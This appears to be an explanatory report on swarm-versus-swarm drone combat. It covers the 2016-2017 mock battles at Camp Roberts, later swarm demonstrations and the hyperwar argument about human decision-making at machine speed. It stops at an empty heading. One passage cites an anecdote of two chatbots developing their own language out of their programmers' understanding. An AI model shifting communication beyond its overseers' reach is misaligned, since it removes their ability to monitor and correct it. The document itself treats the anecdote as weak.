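# Swarm-versus-swarm drone combat and the human role in decisions at machine speed

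## What a drone swarm is and what it means for a human to be in the loop

A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide tasks among themselves, so that one person can direct the group instead of flying each aircraft. In swarm-on-swarm combat, two such groups try to disable each other in the air. It began as an experiment. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School worked towards mock battles of 50 aircraft against 50. *Service Academies Swarm Challenge*, from the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), records that students from three American military academies flew swarms against each other at an army post in California in April 2017. People on the ground did little more than launch the aircraft and send the order to engage.

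Some military writers have taken such systems as a sign that humans are losing control of decisions in battle. Others expect people to keep making the important decisions, or want the law to require it. Much of the disagreement arises because engineers, officers and diplomats use a few terms differently.

### Swarms, crowds and light shows

A group of drones is a swarm only if the drones coordinate with one another. Paul Scharre, in *Unleash the Swarm* (2015), wrote that "a deluge is not a swarm" and contrasted a wolf pack, which coordinates, with a mere group of wolves. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, makes communication the distinguishing feature. Drones in a swarm change their behaviour in response to one another, whereas people coordinate all the movements of what he calls "drones en masse", either live or through a program written beforehand. Human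 attention limits how many drones people can coordinate by hand, while an enemy can jam the links between drones in a swarm.

Confusion about what counts as a swarm usually comes from light shows. Intel flew 1,218 drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics, and Kallenborn cites the show as an example of a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations disarmament institute, doubt that it was one, because an external computer commanded each drone and the drones made no decisions. Their view is stronger, since Kallenborn's own test would class a choreography written in advance as drones en masse. The loose usage persists. When almost 90 drones fell into the water during a light show in Sydney in May 2026, *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) called the display a "thousand-strong swarm".

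DARPA defines a swarm by five characteristics, each a matter of degree. *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)*, a briefing by the manager of a later DARPA swarm programme (Chung, 2021), gives the two ends of each scale.

| Characteristic | Simple end | Complex end |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Ten drones | A thousand |
| Complexity of each agent | A simple machine with one mission system | A capable machine that can make complex decisions in unfamiliar surroundings |
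| Complexity of the collective | Scripted behaviour; drones follow a leader | Drones adapt to one another and reshape their network as they go |
| Variety | Identical drones, all in the air or all on the ground | Different machines working across air and ground |
| Interaction with humans | Remote control or a few fixed functions | Free, intuitive exchange between a person and the swarm |

The Olympic show is at the high end of the scale for number of drones and near the simple end of the other scales. Researchers disagree about where on these scales a true swarm begins. Bates and Quick (2025) use a very strict definition in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*. They exclude groups that follow a leader and groups of a hundred drones under one operator, and they reported in August 2025 that they had seen no true swarm anywhere. Their definition calls for some caution because Bates runs a company that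 licenses the kind of software they find missing.

### Five drones and five targets

To see how drones divide tasks among themselves, suppose that five drones, A to E, must each take a different one of five targets. C, D and E are each hovering beside a target, which leaves A and B to divide targets 1 and 2. All four lie along a straight line that starts at B, with target 1 two kilometres from B, A at three kilometres and target 2 at five.

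Under centralised coordination, every drone reports its position to a single computer, usually aboard one of the drones. The computer compares the total distance the drones would fly under each pairing of drones with targets. If drone A takes target 1 and drone B takes target 2, they fly one and five kilometres, six in all. If they swap targets, they fly two kilometres each, four in all, so the computer chooses the swap and sends every drone its order.

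Under distributed coordination there is no such computer. In a simple auction, each drone calculates its distance to each target and broadcasts it as a bid, and the lowest bid wins. A bids one kilometre for target 1 and gets it, which leaves B with the five-kilometre flight, so the drones settle on the worse plan. Further rounds of bidding can repair it, but they take time, as Scharre's *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) notes.

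The auction handles combat losses better than a central computer does. If the central computer goes down, five drones have no plan, unless the designers have provided a successor (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli mention a rule by which the drone with the lowest tail number takes over). Under the auction, if drone C goes down, the others bid for its target. The auction also needs less communication. Scharre describes two other arrangements. Drones can be grouped into squads under leaders, or they can use "emergent" coordination, in which each drone reacts to its neighbours as birds do in a flock. A swarm with emergent coordination sends no messages for an enemy to jam, but its commander will find it harder to predict.

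How the pairings are produced does not determine what a person decides. An operator can approve all five before any drone moves, whether they came from a central computer or an auction. In *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026) write that in Ukraine, software works out which drone is best placed, based on its location, payload and chances of survival, while the operator confirms the target and decides whether to engage. Fink and Westlake develop such software themselves.

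### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is one attack on one target, from selecting the target to the result. According to *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), defenders stopping a single drone must detect it, locate and track it, identify it, decide which weapon to use, attack, and then assess whether they need to attack again, usually all within minutes. Six steps are enough to show who decides: detect, identify, choose, approve, attack, and assess. Choosing and approving are separate steps because software can match a weapon to a target while a person still controls permission to fire.

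The three standard terms for the human role differ mainly at the approval step.

| Human role | Identify and choose | Approve | Attack and assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Software may propose a target; a person checks it | A person must say yes to each engagement | The drone may steer itself to the approved target |
| On the loop | Software does both while a person watches | The system needs no approval; silence counts as consent | The person can stop the attack, if there is time |
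| Out of the loop | Software does both | Nobody approves the individual attack | Nobody can step in during the fight |

American Security Project's *Hyperwar* gives examples of a human in, on and out of the loop. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, picks out possible targets in drone video and passes them to people, who decide. The Phalanx, a gun that defends ships, can find a target by radar, assess the threat and fire by itself while a person stands ready to abort. The paper classes LOCUST, Raytheon's drone swarm, as out of the loop because operators would find it difficult to control so many drones directly. That reason is weak, since a person who cannot steer fifty drones may still be able to recall them.

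A person can also remain in the loop when drones steer themselves. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) describes a demonstration in Maryland in which an operator marked five points on the camera image of an old tank, one for each of five drones, then lifted a safety cover and pressed a button. The drones flew the last 200 metres on their own and struck the tank one after another with chalk charges. This is called terminal guidance, in which software steers a drone over the last stretch to a target already chosen. The operator identified, chose and approved the target, and the drones carried out only the attack.

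A bare launch command is harder to place. It is a high-level command, an order to the whole swarm that leaves the drones to divide up the tasks. A commander who orders a swarm to take off, search an area and engage any hostile drones there gives approval before the first step on the list, when nobody has yet detected a target. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that by then people may already have set the objectives, gathered intelligence, identified potential targets, chosen the weapon and set the conditions for using it. They also describe a US Air Force test of 103 small drones, called Perdix, in which planners asked for a flight plan for each drone and had to learn to think in terms of a "box" of airspace instead.

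The commander's role after launch depends on whether the radio link works and whether there is time to use it. With both, the commander is on the loop. If jamming cuts the link, or the fight ends before anyone can react, the same command leaves the commander out of the loop. Labels for whole weapons are therefore misleading, and official language has not solved the problem. Tan (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

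### Machine speed and the OODA loop

The case for taking people out of the loop rests largely on an idea of John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and strategist. Boyd described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. A pilot sees an aircraft, works out what it is doing, picks a response and carries it out, and the result gives both sides something new to observe. The usual lesson is that the faster side wins because it changes the situation before the slower side has understood it. Critics dispute both this lesson and whether it reflects what Boyd meant. In 2017, John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the founder of an AI company, took the lesson to its extreme when they described "hyperwar", a conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the loop.

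Such a conflict would move at machine speed, meaning that computers would set the pace of sensing, deciding and acting, and a person could not approve each step. Fast weapons can create this pace, but so can many slow ones, since fifty slow drones that arrive together leave little time to deal with each. Scharre told the US Senate in *Future of Warfare* (CNAS, 2015) that at least 30 countries already had automated defences against rocket and missile salvos that could overwhelm human operators. Armies had therefore handed some decisions to machines well before they faced drone swarms.

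### Why answer a swarm with a swarm

Scharre also made an early public case, in *Counter-Swarm* (2015), for using one drone swarm to defend against another. He began with cost. A defender who fires a million-dollar missile at a thousand-dollar drone spends a thousand times what the attacker loses, and can run out of missiles first. Almost all current defences also engage only one target at a time, Pettyjohn told Breaking Defense. An attacker who sends enough drones at once will therefore get some through. A second swarm could engage many attackers at once at a tolerable cost, if it was cheaper or more effective than the first. Scharre expected better algorithms to matter more in such a fight than better aircraft.

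Not all of these reasons call for a swarm. Cost favours cheap interceptors, which are drones built to destroy other drones in flight, but a person can fly one. Saturation calls for many defenders at once, but an army with enough pilots could supply them. Coordination becomes essential when pilots run short, or when two interceptors chase one attacker while another gets past. Bates and Quick illustrate this with an imagined battle of 500 drones against 500, in which each drone on one side attacks a nearby enemy, while those on the other side divide the targets one to one and save ammunition. The example shows how coordination helps, but it isn't evidence of how much.

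Scharre listed other defenses against swarms: lasers, machine guns, jamming that would break a swarm into uncoordinated drones, and even hijacking the swarm. High-powered microwaves can disable the electronics of many drones at once, but in 2015 their range was long enough for only some uses. Ten years later, Pettyjohn and Campbell rated them the technology most capable of defeating swarms. Swarms could therefore become common without fighting each other. Even with counter-swarms, Scharre wanted humans in the loop for the use of force, partly because an enemy who hacked the swarm would then also have to fake the human order.

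### Four views and five questions

Believers in hyperwar argue that machines will act faster than people can follow, so a side that waits for human approval will lose to one that does not. They expect people to keep setting strategy but leave decisions during combat to machines.

Many officers and engineers argue that humans can keep control by setting limits before the fight. A commander chooses the area, the duration, the permitted targets and the conditions for attack, and the swarm acts within those limits. On this view, a person can command an individual engagement without taking part in it.

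Campaigners and many governments argue that the law must require human control, however fast a battle moves. Their standard is "meaningful human control," which means that people must understand what a weapon will attack and be able to limit it. An order to launch may fall well short of that standard.

The remaining view is that speed matters less than its advocates claim. Acting faster does not correct a bad decision, and good information, sound judgement and greater numbers may decide more fights than a faster decision cycle does.

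These views differ on five questions, the first of which is who decides in the systems now in use. Whether hyperwar has begun or remains a forecast depends on whether operators still approve each target in a war full of drones.

A person could approve each attack in a drone fight if they had minutes to decide, but with only seconds they might be able only to veto an attack, or might not be able to intervene at all.

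Engineers use the term fan-out for the number of drones one person can understand and direct. Beyond that number, a supervisor may be on the loop in name only.

The hyperwar argument depends on the claim that the side with fewer human decisions wins. If that claim is false, much of the pressure to remove people from the loop disappears.

Limits that a commander sets before launch may work against a predictable enemy but fail against another swarm that reacts to every move. If the two swarms misread each other's actions, people on both sides may be too slow to stop the fighting.

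## The flight experiments in which swarms fought swarms

The Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, wanted to hold a tournament. In each battle, two teams of 50 drones would fight over the same airspace while defending a valuable unit on the ground, attacking the other team's unit, or both. Buettner (2017), in *A Swarm vs. Swarm Autonomous Systems Grand Challenge Competition*, hoped the tournament would yield better tactics for using swarms and cheaper ways of stopping them. The school had flown one team of 50 by 2015. The battles that followed were smaller, and they still make up most of the public evidence on how swarms fight each other.

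### Fifty aircraft and two operators

On August 27, 2015, the school's robotics laboratory flew 50 aircraft at once over Camp Roberts, a National Guard base in central California. Its previous record, set five weeks earlier, was 30. According to the U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015), two operators controlled all 50, a task that would once have required one operator per aircraft.

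The aircraft was the Zephyr II, a foam model that weighed 2.5 kilograms and had a wingspan of 1.45 metres. It cruised at 18 metres per second, about 65 kilometres an hour, and could fly for about 50 minutes. *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement and colleagues, 2016) explains how the team built a fleet of them. The team aimed to spend no more than $1,000 on each aircraft, not counting labour, and bought nearly all the parts from hobby suppliers.

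Each aircraft carried two computers. One was an autopilot that kept it flying. The other, about as powerful as a smartphone of the time, worked out where the aircraft should go next and kept sending the autopilot new points to fly towards.

Coordination depended on short radio messages. Every aircraft broadcast its position over Wi-Fi ten times a second, moving less than two metres between broadcasts. Each aircraft used these messages to build its own picture of the whole swarm, and filled gaps by estimating how far the others had flown since it last heard from them. The people on the ground usually sent instructions in a single broadcast to many or all of the aircraft, which then divided the tasks among themselves.

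That day the aircraft flew a simple follow-the-leader behaviour. Each one chose the highest aircraft in its group as its leader, so no central computer had to announce the choice. The rule works only if the aircraft have similar information about the swarm, since two aircraft with different information could follow different leaders.

Earlier trials with ordinary control stations had not got past five or six aircraft at a time. Chung and colleagues divided the work by function rather than adding an operator for every few aircraft. A "swarm monitor" watched all the aircraft for faults and a "swarm operator" told them which behaviour to carry out, but neither had to steer them.

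The flight needed more people than its two operators. Technicians prepared 68 aircraft because they had learned from experience to get four ready for every three they wanted to fly. At 20 minutes each, preparing 50 aircraft at a single station would have taken more than 16 hours, so the team ran three stations and cut the checks to under ten minutes. A launch crew then sent the aircraft up one at a time, on average every 33.5 seconds. One aircraft behaved oddly and had to come down under manual control, so the crew launched a 51st. The launches took just over 28 minutes, so the first aircraft had used more than half its battery before the last one took off. Fifty aircraft were in the air together for 9 minutes and 45 seconds.

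The radio links were also less reliable than the design suggests, even though nobody was trying to interfere with them. On the ground, each aircraft generally received six to ten of the ten messages that each of the others sent every second. At one point during the launch, almost no messages got through between the air and the ground. Once all the aircraft were flying, in two stacks of 25, those in one stack received noticeably fewer messages from those in the other.

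### The first battles between teams

The Naval Postgraduate School first tried a battle on November 3, 2016, when its researchers and partner institutions flew ten aircraft against ten at Camp Roberts in a form of capture the flag. A team could take the other's flag by landing an aircraft within a set distance of it, and protect its own by "tagging" attackers in the air. The school called the test a success but gave no score. It also announced a battle against the Georgia Tech Research Institute for February and a contest between military academies for April.

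Both institutions describe the February battle as the first of its kind. If ten aircraft had already flown against ten in November, February was only the first fight between swarms whose software came from separate institutions. That was a better test, because neither team had written the software it fought against.

The swarm dogfight very likely took place on February 9, 2017. Both teams' full accounts give that date: the longer article from the Naval Postgraduate School and Georgia Tech's *Swarms of Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Test New Dogfighting Skills*. A photo caption in Chagoya's *NPS, Academic Partners Take to the Skies in First-Ever UAV Swarm Dogfight* gives February 16.

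Each team launched ten Zephyrs, but two on one side had technical trouble at launch, which left ten against eight. The aircraft on both sides were physically identical, but the two institutions had written different software for choosing actions, working together and communicating. The teams flew three sorties to compare different algorithms. The foam aircraft could not shoot, so a computer on the ground determined when one would have been in a position to attack another.

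Timothy Chung, who had helped found the school's laboratory and by then managed the research at DARPA, described the fight to the school's reporter. The two swarms began on opposite sides of a line through a column of airspace. The aircraft in each swarm arranged themselves in a pattern and picked as leader whichever was best placed to engage the enemy. They kept revising their ranks during the fight, and moved singly or in groups into attacking or defensive patterns.

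Don Davis, who headed the robotics division at the Georgia Tech institute, said that as far as he knew, nobody had previously flown two autonomous swarms against each other with "no human control" beyond high-level commands or "a message to engage". A safety pilot stood by to take over any aircraft, and the autopilots had built-in limits, such as airspace boundaries.

People played a very small part in the six steps of an engagement. The aircraft hardly needed to detect or identify one another, because GPS tracking gave each one the positions of all the others. Software chose the targets, and people gave their approval in advance, for the whole swarm, when they sent the message to engage. The attack was simulated, and the ground computer assessed it. A safety pilot could step in during the fight and so was literally on the loop, but the pilot's job was to prevent accidents, not to judge targets.

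People had a much larger part in deciding how the aircraft would behave. Georgia Tech tested its tactics in a simulator that ran 30 times faster than real time, then ran the promising ones on the same computers that the aircraft would carry before flying them. Engineers kept revising the tactics at the airfield. Kevin DeMarco, one of the institute's engineers, told the Naval Postgraduate School that his team could email new code to colleagues in Georgia, who would check it on powerful computers and send it back for loading into the aircraft. The swarm was therefore autonomous only during each sortie, because engineers could change its tactics between flights.

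Accounts of the February battle describe only tactics familiar to human pilots, such as taking up a good position, choosing a leader and switching between attack and defence. The institute was using machine learning mainly to improve its software's performance and to recognise when a given tactic might help. Davis thought that machine learning might also find tactics "that a human would never think of", an idea that is one source of the claim that humans will no longer be able to understand battles.

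The school won one match, tied one and lost one. Because the record was even and the algorithms varied from one sortie to the next, the matches provide almost no evidence of whose approach was better. Kevin Jones, who ran the school's launches and recoveries, said there was no significant technical difference between a fight of ten against ten and the planned fight of 50 against 50, but the April contest soon gave reason to doubt this.

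### The academies' tournament

DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Pushes the Boundaries of Autonomous Swarm Capabilities* (2017) covers three days of battles, from April 23 to 25, between the US Military, Naval and Air Force academies. More than 40 students had spent eight months preparing. No team had flown more than four aircraft at once before arriving at Camp Roberts, but each side flew 20 on the first day.

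The teams fought in 30-minute rounds in a "Battle Cube", a block of airspace 500 metres on each side whose floor was 78 metres above the ground. Each team received 20 fixed-wing aircraft and 20 quadrotors (small helicopters with four rotors) and could use up to 25 of them at a time. Each team had to protect its flag, a large inflatable target on the ground. Teams earned points by tagging enemy aircraft with simulated weapons, by landing an aircraft on the enemy's flag, and by launching many aircraft quickly and keeping them in the air.

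| Match | Aircraft competing | Tags in the air | Landings on the flag | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 23: Air Force v Army | 20 v 20 | 13 v 6 | 0 v 1 | 58–30 |
| April 24: Navy v Army | 20 v 25 | 16 v 8 | 5 v 3 | 70–37 |
| April 25: Navy v Air Force | 25 v 25 | 19 v 18 | 6 v 4 | 86–81 |

In the first match the Army took an early lead, but the Air Force built up a larger swarm more quickly, which DARPA considered decisive. Davis also said afterwards that the team that got into the air first had an advantage. It is unclear how much of that advantage came from fighting, because launching quickly gave a team more aircraft to fight with but also earned it points. A good ground crew could therefore raise the team's score without any of its aircraft tagging an opponent.

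The Navy won the second match easily with the smaller swarm. Quadrotors made only one tag in the air, so the Navy's 11 fixed-wing aircraft and the Army's 17 did nearly all the aerial fighting. The Navy's fixed-wing aircraft made about three times as many tags each as the Army's. Better tactics could explain this, but so could better flying conditions, more reliable aircraft or luck, and one match isn't enough to separate these explanations.

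In the championship, the lead changed four times, and the Navy finished ahead of the Air Force by one tag and two landings. Each team launched the maximum of 30 aircraft the rules allowed, 25 to compete and five to circle in reserve, so 60 were in the air at once.

Those 60 aircraft pushed the communications network to its limits, even though DARPA had built and tested it for the occasion. Both teams found it harder to send commands and update their tactics. A battle of 50 against 50 would have put at least 100 aircraft in the same airspace. Jones may have been right that the flight software would work at that size, but the radio network was an obstacle to flying more aircraft.

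The students were evidently still directing the swarm during the match by choosing and changing its tactics, although nobody approved individual attacks. If they had only launched their aircraft and given the order to engage, the crowded network would not have hindered them. Their role was larger than the one Davis described for February, but they lost some of it when the swarms grew, because radio capacity was limited and not because the fighting was too fast.

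At the Zephyr II's cruising speed, an aircraft would cross the 500-metre cube in about 28 seconds, and two flying head-on from opposite sides would meet in about 14. Yet the six swarms made only 80 tags in total across three matches. Even if each match lasted only one 30-minute round, that is less than one tag a minute. Several aircraft may have tagged each other at nearly the same moment, but the swarms did not lose most of their aircraft within seconds.

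### How much of it was swarming

Georgia Tech's *Student Teams Compete in Service Academies Swarm Challenge* describes "Greedy Shooter", one of the tactics the students flew, in which each aircraft pursued the nearest enemy regardless of what its teammates were doing. Several aircraft might therefore chase the same enemy while other enemies went unpursued. DeMarco reported a 50 per cent success rate for the tactic in simulation.

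Charles Pippin, a scientist at the institute, had written a more cooperative alternative. His algorithm let the aircraft divide up the targets by exchanging messages, without a leader, much as in the simple auction described earlier. Neither DARPA nor Georgia Tech reports which academy used which tactic in which match, so the scores can't be used to determine whether the cooperative tactic worked better than the greedy one.

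DeMarco warned that many aircraft following simple rules can make a swarm seem more intelligent than it is. His colleagues were comparing swarm tactics with the old practice of flying in teams of two, and they found that pairs had advantages over more complicated algorithms even when computers tracked every aircraft. The institute hoped to solve two-against-two combat first and then extend the lessons to a swarm.

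By the strict definitions, a team of Greedy Shooters in the 2017 battles was a crowd of autonomous aircraft rather than a swarm. Nobody was steering them, which supports the view that people can give up control of the individual attack. But a person who reads the rule "attack the nearest enemy" knows quite well what each aircraft will try to do, so these flights are poor evidence that swarm tactics are beyond human understanding.

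### What the mock battles left out

The flights of 2016 and 2017 showed that two groups of cheap aircraft could fight a mock battle in the same airspace without people on the ground having to pick the targets. To achieve this, the organisers removed most of what makes an air battle difficult.

The largest omission was sensing. In the February battle, every aircraft learned the positions of all the others by GPS, including the enemy's. Each aircraft also had information about every other in April, and Georgia Tech acknowledged that this would not be the case in real combat. A real enemy would not broadcast its position several times a second, so a swarm at war would have to find hostile aircraft with cameras or radar and tell them apart from its own side, birds and civilian aircraft. At Camp Roberts, anything in the cube that belonged to the other team was a legitimate target, so there was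 little chance of the mistakes that most worry people who want a human to approve each attack.

The weapons were also imaginary. Tags were calculated from the positions of two aircraft, whereas real weapons can miss, jam or run out of ammunition, and wreckage can fall on people below. Nobody had to decide whether an attack was worth its consequences, because the worst result was a lost point.

The game did not include jamming, and the radio links had struggled even without it. A jammed swarm might lose its shared picture, its orders from the ground, or both. The trials do not show how well either team's tactics would have worked under jamming.

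The two sides had also agreed on the boundaries, the flags and when to stop, as real enemies would not. In February they flew the same model of aircraft, and in April DARPA supplied every team with the same two types. Each side could therefore surprise the other with its tactics, but not with its equipment or aims.

There were also only three sorties and three matches, which is enough to show that something works, but not to measure how its success depends on numbers, speed, range and tactics. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School have since turned to simulation to measure this. Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* that such measurements take a very large number of runs, which is often infeasible with real aircraft.

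### Later flights, mostly without an opponent

Few flights in which one group of drones fought another have become public since 2017, though armed forces may well have held others in secret. In most published flights, swarms search, fly in formation or strike targets on the ground.

DARPA's next swarm programme, OFFSET, worked on much larger groups that mixed aircraft and ground vehicles. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) counts 81 aircraft and ten ground vehicles in the launch zone for one OFFSET exercise, and examines how to keep the swarm's vehicles out of each other's way. The swarm also included virtual vehicles that the operators' system treated exactly like real ones. These made the swarm look bigger on the screen but could not collide or block a flight path, so analysts assessing how well a large swarm flies have to count only the physical vehicles.

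China has flown large swarms too. *Review on current status and technology method of unmanned swarm test evaluation* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists flights of 67, 119 and 200 fixed-wing drones in 2016 and 2017, in which the aircraft gathered in the air, split into groups and practised encircling targets. In 2018 Chinese researchers tested a way of dividing tasks modelled on the behaviour of wolf packs. The review's tables, which run to 2020, contain no battle between two swarms, but they also omit the American battles of 2017, so they could also have missed a Chinese one.

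More recent Chinese reports focus on how many drones one person can send out. In January 2026 state television showed the National University of Defence Technology testing a swarm, which Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) describes as designed for reconnaissance and strikes on several targets at once. Huanqiu's *大规模、全自主!我国无人机蜂群战力硬核盘点*, a Chinese survey of the country's swarms, reports that one technician can control 96 drones of a system called Atlas, whose launch vehicle releases a drone every three seconds. In a demonstration on a training ground, the Atlas swarm had to pick out a command vehicle from three similar-looking targets and strike it, and the targets did not fight back.

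When Chinese forces have practised against drone swarms, they have used weapons other than swarms of their own. *Chinese drill against UAV swarm yields limited success* (Kadidal, Pandey and Pardhi) describes an exercise in which air-defence troops faced at least 11 or 12 commercial-type drones and needed both guns and missiles to destroy them. The Asia Society (2026) describes naval training in which ships try to shoot down several waves of low-flying attack drones.

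In January 2026 a single operator at Camp Blanding, Florida, commanded three types of armed drone, which struck their targets almost simultaneously. A defence official told DefenseScoop (2026) that it was the first "kinetic" drone swarm on American soil, meaning one carrying live weapons. The test came nearly nine years after the academies' mock battles. In the British Army's 2026 experiment, swarms from Britain, the United States and Australia flew together and shared data through a common language, which the army's *Strength in swarms* presents as the main achievement.

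Camp Blanding was also to host a larger event in June 2026, the second "Crucible" of a Pentagon programme named Swarm Forge. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) reported that entrants needed at least four aircraft that could operate at once and find and strike targets with "minimal operator intervention" while remaining under "meaningful human command". The Pentagon considered these requirements compatible, and they can be if the command comes before the attack. Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, lists the companies, including Lockheed Martin, chosen from a record 133 submissions.

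Uncrewed aircraft much larger than foam models have begun to practise air combat as a group. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported in November that Shield AI's software had flown such aircraft in formation for the first time and carried out tactics for fighting opponents beyond visual range. The US Air Force is developing these aircraft to fight alongside piloted jets.

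Laboratories have studied the chase itself, usually with a simulated evader. In *Online Planning for Multi-UAV Pursuit-Evasion in Unknown Environments Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), three real quadrotors with a top speed of one metre per second chased a simulated evader. The researchers trained the control software in simulation. When they rewarded it only for catching the evader, it did well in simulation but crashed the real drones by flying too aggressively. A second stage of training, which also rewarded smooth flight, fixed this.

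*Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a faster setup, with one real pursuer and one simulated evader in an indoor arena eight metres square and five metres high. Cameras around the room gave the pursuer's software its exact position 200 times a second. Both experiments test whether tactics learned in simulation carry over to real aircraft, which any trained swarm would need. Neither involved two groups, and both supplied positions that drones would have to work out for themselves outdoors.

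### The T-REX demonstration

The clearest later case of one swarm sent against another is a demonstration at T-REX, a US Army technology exercise. The only detailed public account comes from Lockheed Martin (2026), the company that makes the system. The account, published on September 9, reads partly as an advertisement, so its claims of success should be read with some caution.

The system, named CARI, launches defensive drones from a truck. When a radar detects a hostile "red" swarm, it alerts CARI's software, which orders the launcher to release the "blue" drones without waiting for a person. The software then calculates where to block the attackers and assigns each blue drone a position in a three-dimensional "wall" across their path. If the red swarm moves, speeds up or splits, the software recalculates the positions and reshapes the wall. A single operator manages the blue swarm from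 a ground station. When the operator switches on terminal guidance, the blue drones can lock onto individual red aircraft and intercept them.

This goes beyond the 2017 battles at Camp Roberts, where the aircraft received each other's positions by GPS, because a radar found the red swarm. The company also reports that the wall remained effective after two blue drones briefly lost their connection, which is a small test of link failure. It does not report deliberate jamming.

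In other ways the demonstration was less of a fight than the one at Camp Roberts, where both sides could tag each other. The red swarm at T-REX seems only to have tried to get past the blue drones. Lockheed Martin doesn't say how many drones each side flew or how many interceptions there were. Its list of results includes a terminal-guidance lock "establishing the ability for active intercepts", which may mean that the blue drones locked onto targets without hitting any. Without the drone and interception counts, outsiders can't tell whether the wall would stop a determined attack or how many blue drones that would take.

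The human role had also changed since 2017. At Camp Roberts, people launched their aircraft and later sent the message to engage. At T-REX, software launched the aircraft, and the operator's main decision was the switch to terminal guidance at the end. Lockheed Martin does not specify how much that switch authorised. If the operator made it separately for each red aircraft, a person was in the loop for every interception. If one switch released the whole blue swarm, it was a high-level command of the kind Davis described, but given later in the fight, when the operator could already see the approaching aircraft.

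## The view that combat will move beyond human decision

The idea that machines will displace people from battlefield decisions predates the flights at Camp Roberts. Adams (2001) argued in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* that new weapons would be too fast, small and numerous for people to direct, and would create an environment too complex for them. The US Army War College published the article in its quarterly, *Parameters*, and republished it in 2011. Other writers have since given the idea new names. Two of the college's professors have explained how it could happen in an army that requires human approval.

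### Too fast to follow or too complex to understand

Adams claimed that war is moving beyond human senses and reactions, because weapons will be too small to notice or will act before a person can respond. Adams separately claimed that war is moving beyond human comprehension, so that people could not make sense of a battle even with time to study it.

A slow-motion replay would help to tell these apart. If engineers can watch a recording of a swarm fight and explain why each drone did what it did, they can understand the fight, even if it may have been too fast for them at the time. They could probably explain the battles of 2017, which used tactics as simple as "attack the nearest enemy". If a swarm had learned its tactics by trial and error, they might be unable to explain its actions however slowly they played the recording.

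An army whose only problem is the speed of combat can still write rules before a fight and learn from the recording afterwards. It can't be confident of doing either if its officers don't understand their own swarm.

The claim about speed has better evidence than the claim about comprehension, because armies had already automated their defences against rocket salvos. One of the best-known examples for comprehension is the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. In *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of Chinese military writing on AI, Kania (2017) found that the match had prompted high-level seminars in the Chinese armed forces. Influential strategists concluded that AI could do the kind of analysis that war requires, and might surpass the human mind at it. Each player had hours to think, so AlphaGo's victory did not depend on reaction time.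 But Go has fixed rules and a board that both players can see in full, and professionals have since studied the program's moves and learned from them.

Zweibelson (2023), in *The Demise of Natural-Born Killers through Human-Machine Teamings Yet to Come*, gives a more general reason to expect trouble: when a program learns from data, its programmers can soon become unable to trace what it has learned. Zweibelson's example is a pair of Facebook chatbots that gradually developed their own language until the programmers shut them down. The example is weak, and Zweibelson concedes that the story may be "overblown".

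### Hyperwar

John Allen and Amir Husain, who gave "hyperwar" its current meaning in 2017, were mainly interested in speed and numbers. The word dates from the Second World War, when it meant a global war fought in many theatres at once. In their later book *Hyperwar*, they kept the idea of simultaneous events but applied it to decisions.

Husain and Allen start from the limits of human decision-makers, who are slow, can attend to only a few things at once and get tired. Software does not tire, and an army can copy it onto cheap hardware, which they say would give commanders "an infinite supply of tactical, operational, and strategic decision-making". On fatigue, they cite research in which judges short of glucose supposedly decided appeals wrongly. That research is disputed, partly because the judges did not hear their cases in random order, though few people would deny that tired officers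 make mistakes.

Husain and Allen base their military argument on concentration. A small force can beat a larger one if it gathers where the enemy cannot bring up reinforcements in time. Its commanders must pick the place, assign targets, manoeuvre and avoid return fire, all at once. Husain and Allen expect machines to coordinate a large group of drones well enough to gather, strike and scatter before the enemy responds, and to repeat this until they have worn down a much bigger army. On this account, people fall behind because they have too many decisions to make at the same time, even if each one would be easy.

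In their view, the drones would need onboard decision-making software. The radio delay in remote control makes fast air-to-air combat difficult, and an enemy can jam the link.

In the C4ISRNET interview *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), Husain predicted that AI would shrink the OODA cycle "to nothingness" and make it almost impossible to keep humans in the loop "in most places". Even in hyperwar, he expected people to decide whether to start a war and commanders to keep supplying "intent". In low-intensity conflicts, he said, a person might have to pull the trigger for the foreseeable future. He also warned that giving up human control too soon would put safety and transparency at risk.

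Allen and Husain (2021), in *AI Will Change War*, urged the United States to adopt "safer, more explainable AI systems", which would make little sense if they thought no one could understand such systems. They agree with Adams about speed and numbers, but may not share his view on whether people can understand the machines.

Both men had a commercial interest in the subject. The author notes to an article by Allen and Husain disclose that Husain founded the AI company SparkCognition and that Allen sat on its board. The company's own press published *Hyperwar*. These ties are a reason to be careful with Husain's statement in August 2017 that hyperwar "is here", though they don't make the two men wrong. Four months earlier, the most advanced publicly known swarm battles had produced less than one simulated hit a minute.

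### The battlefield singularity

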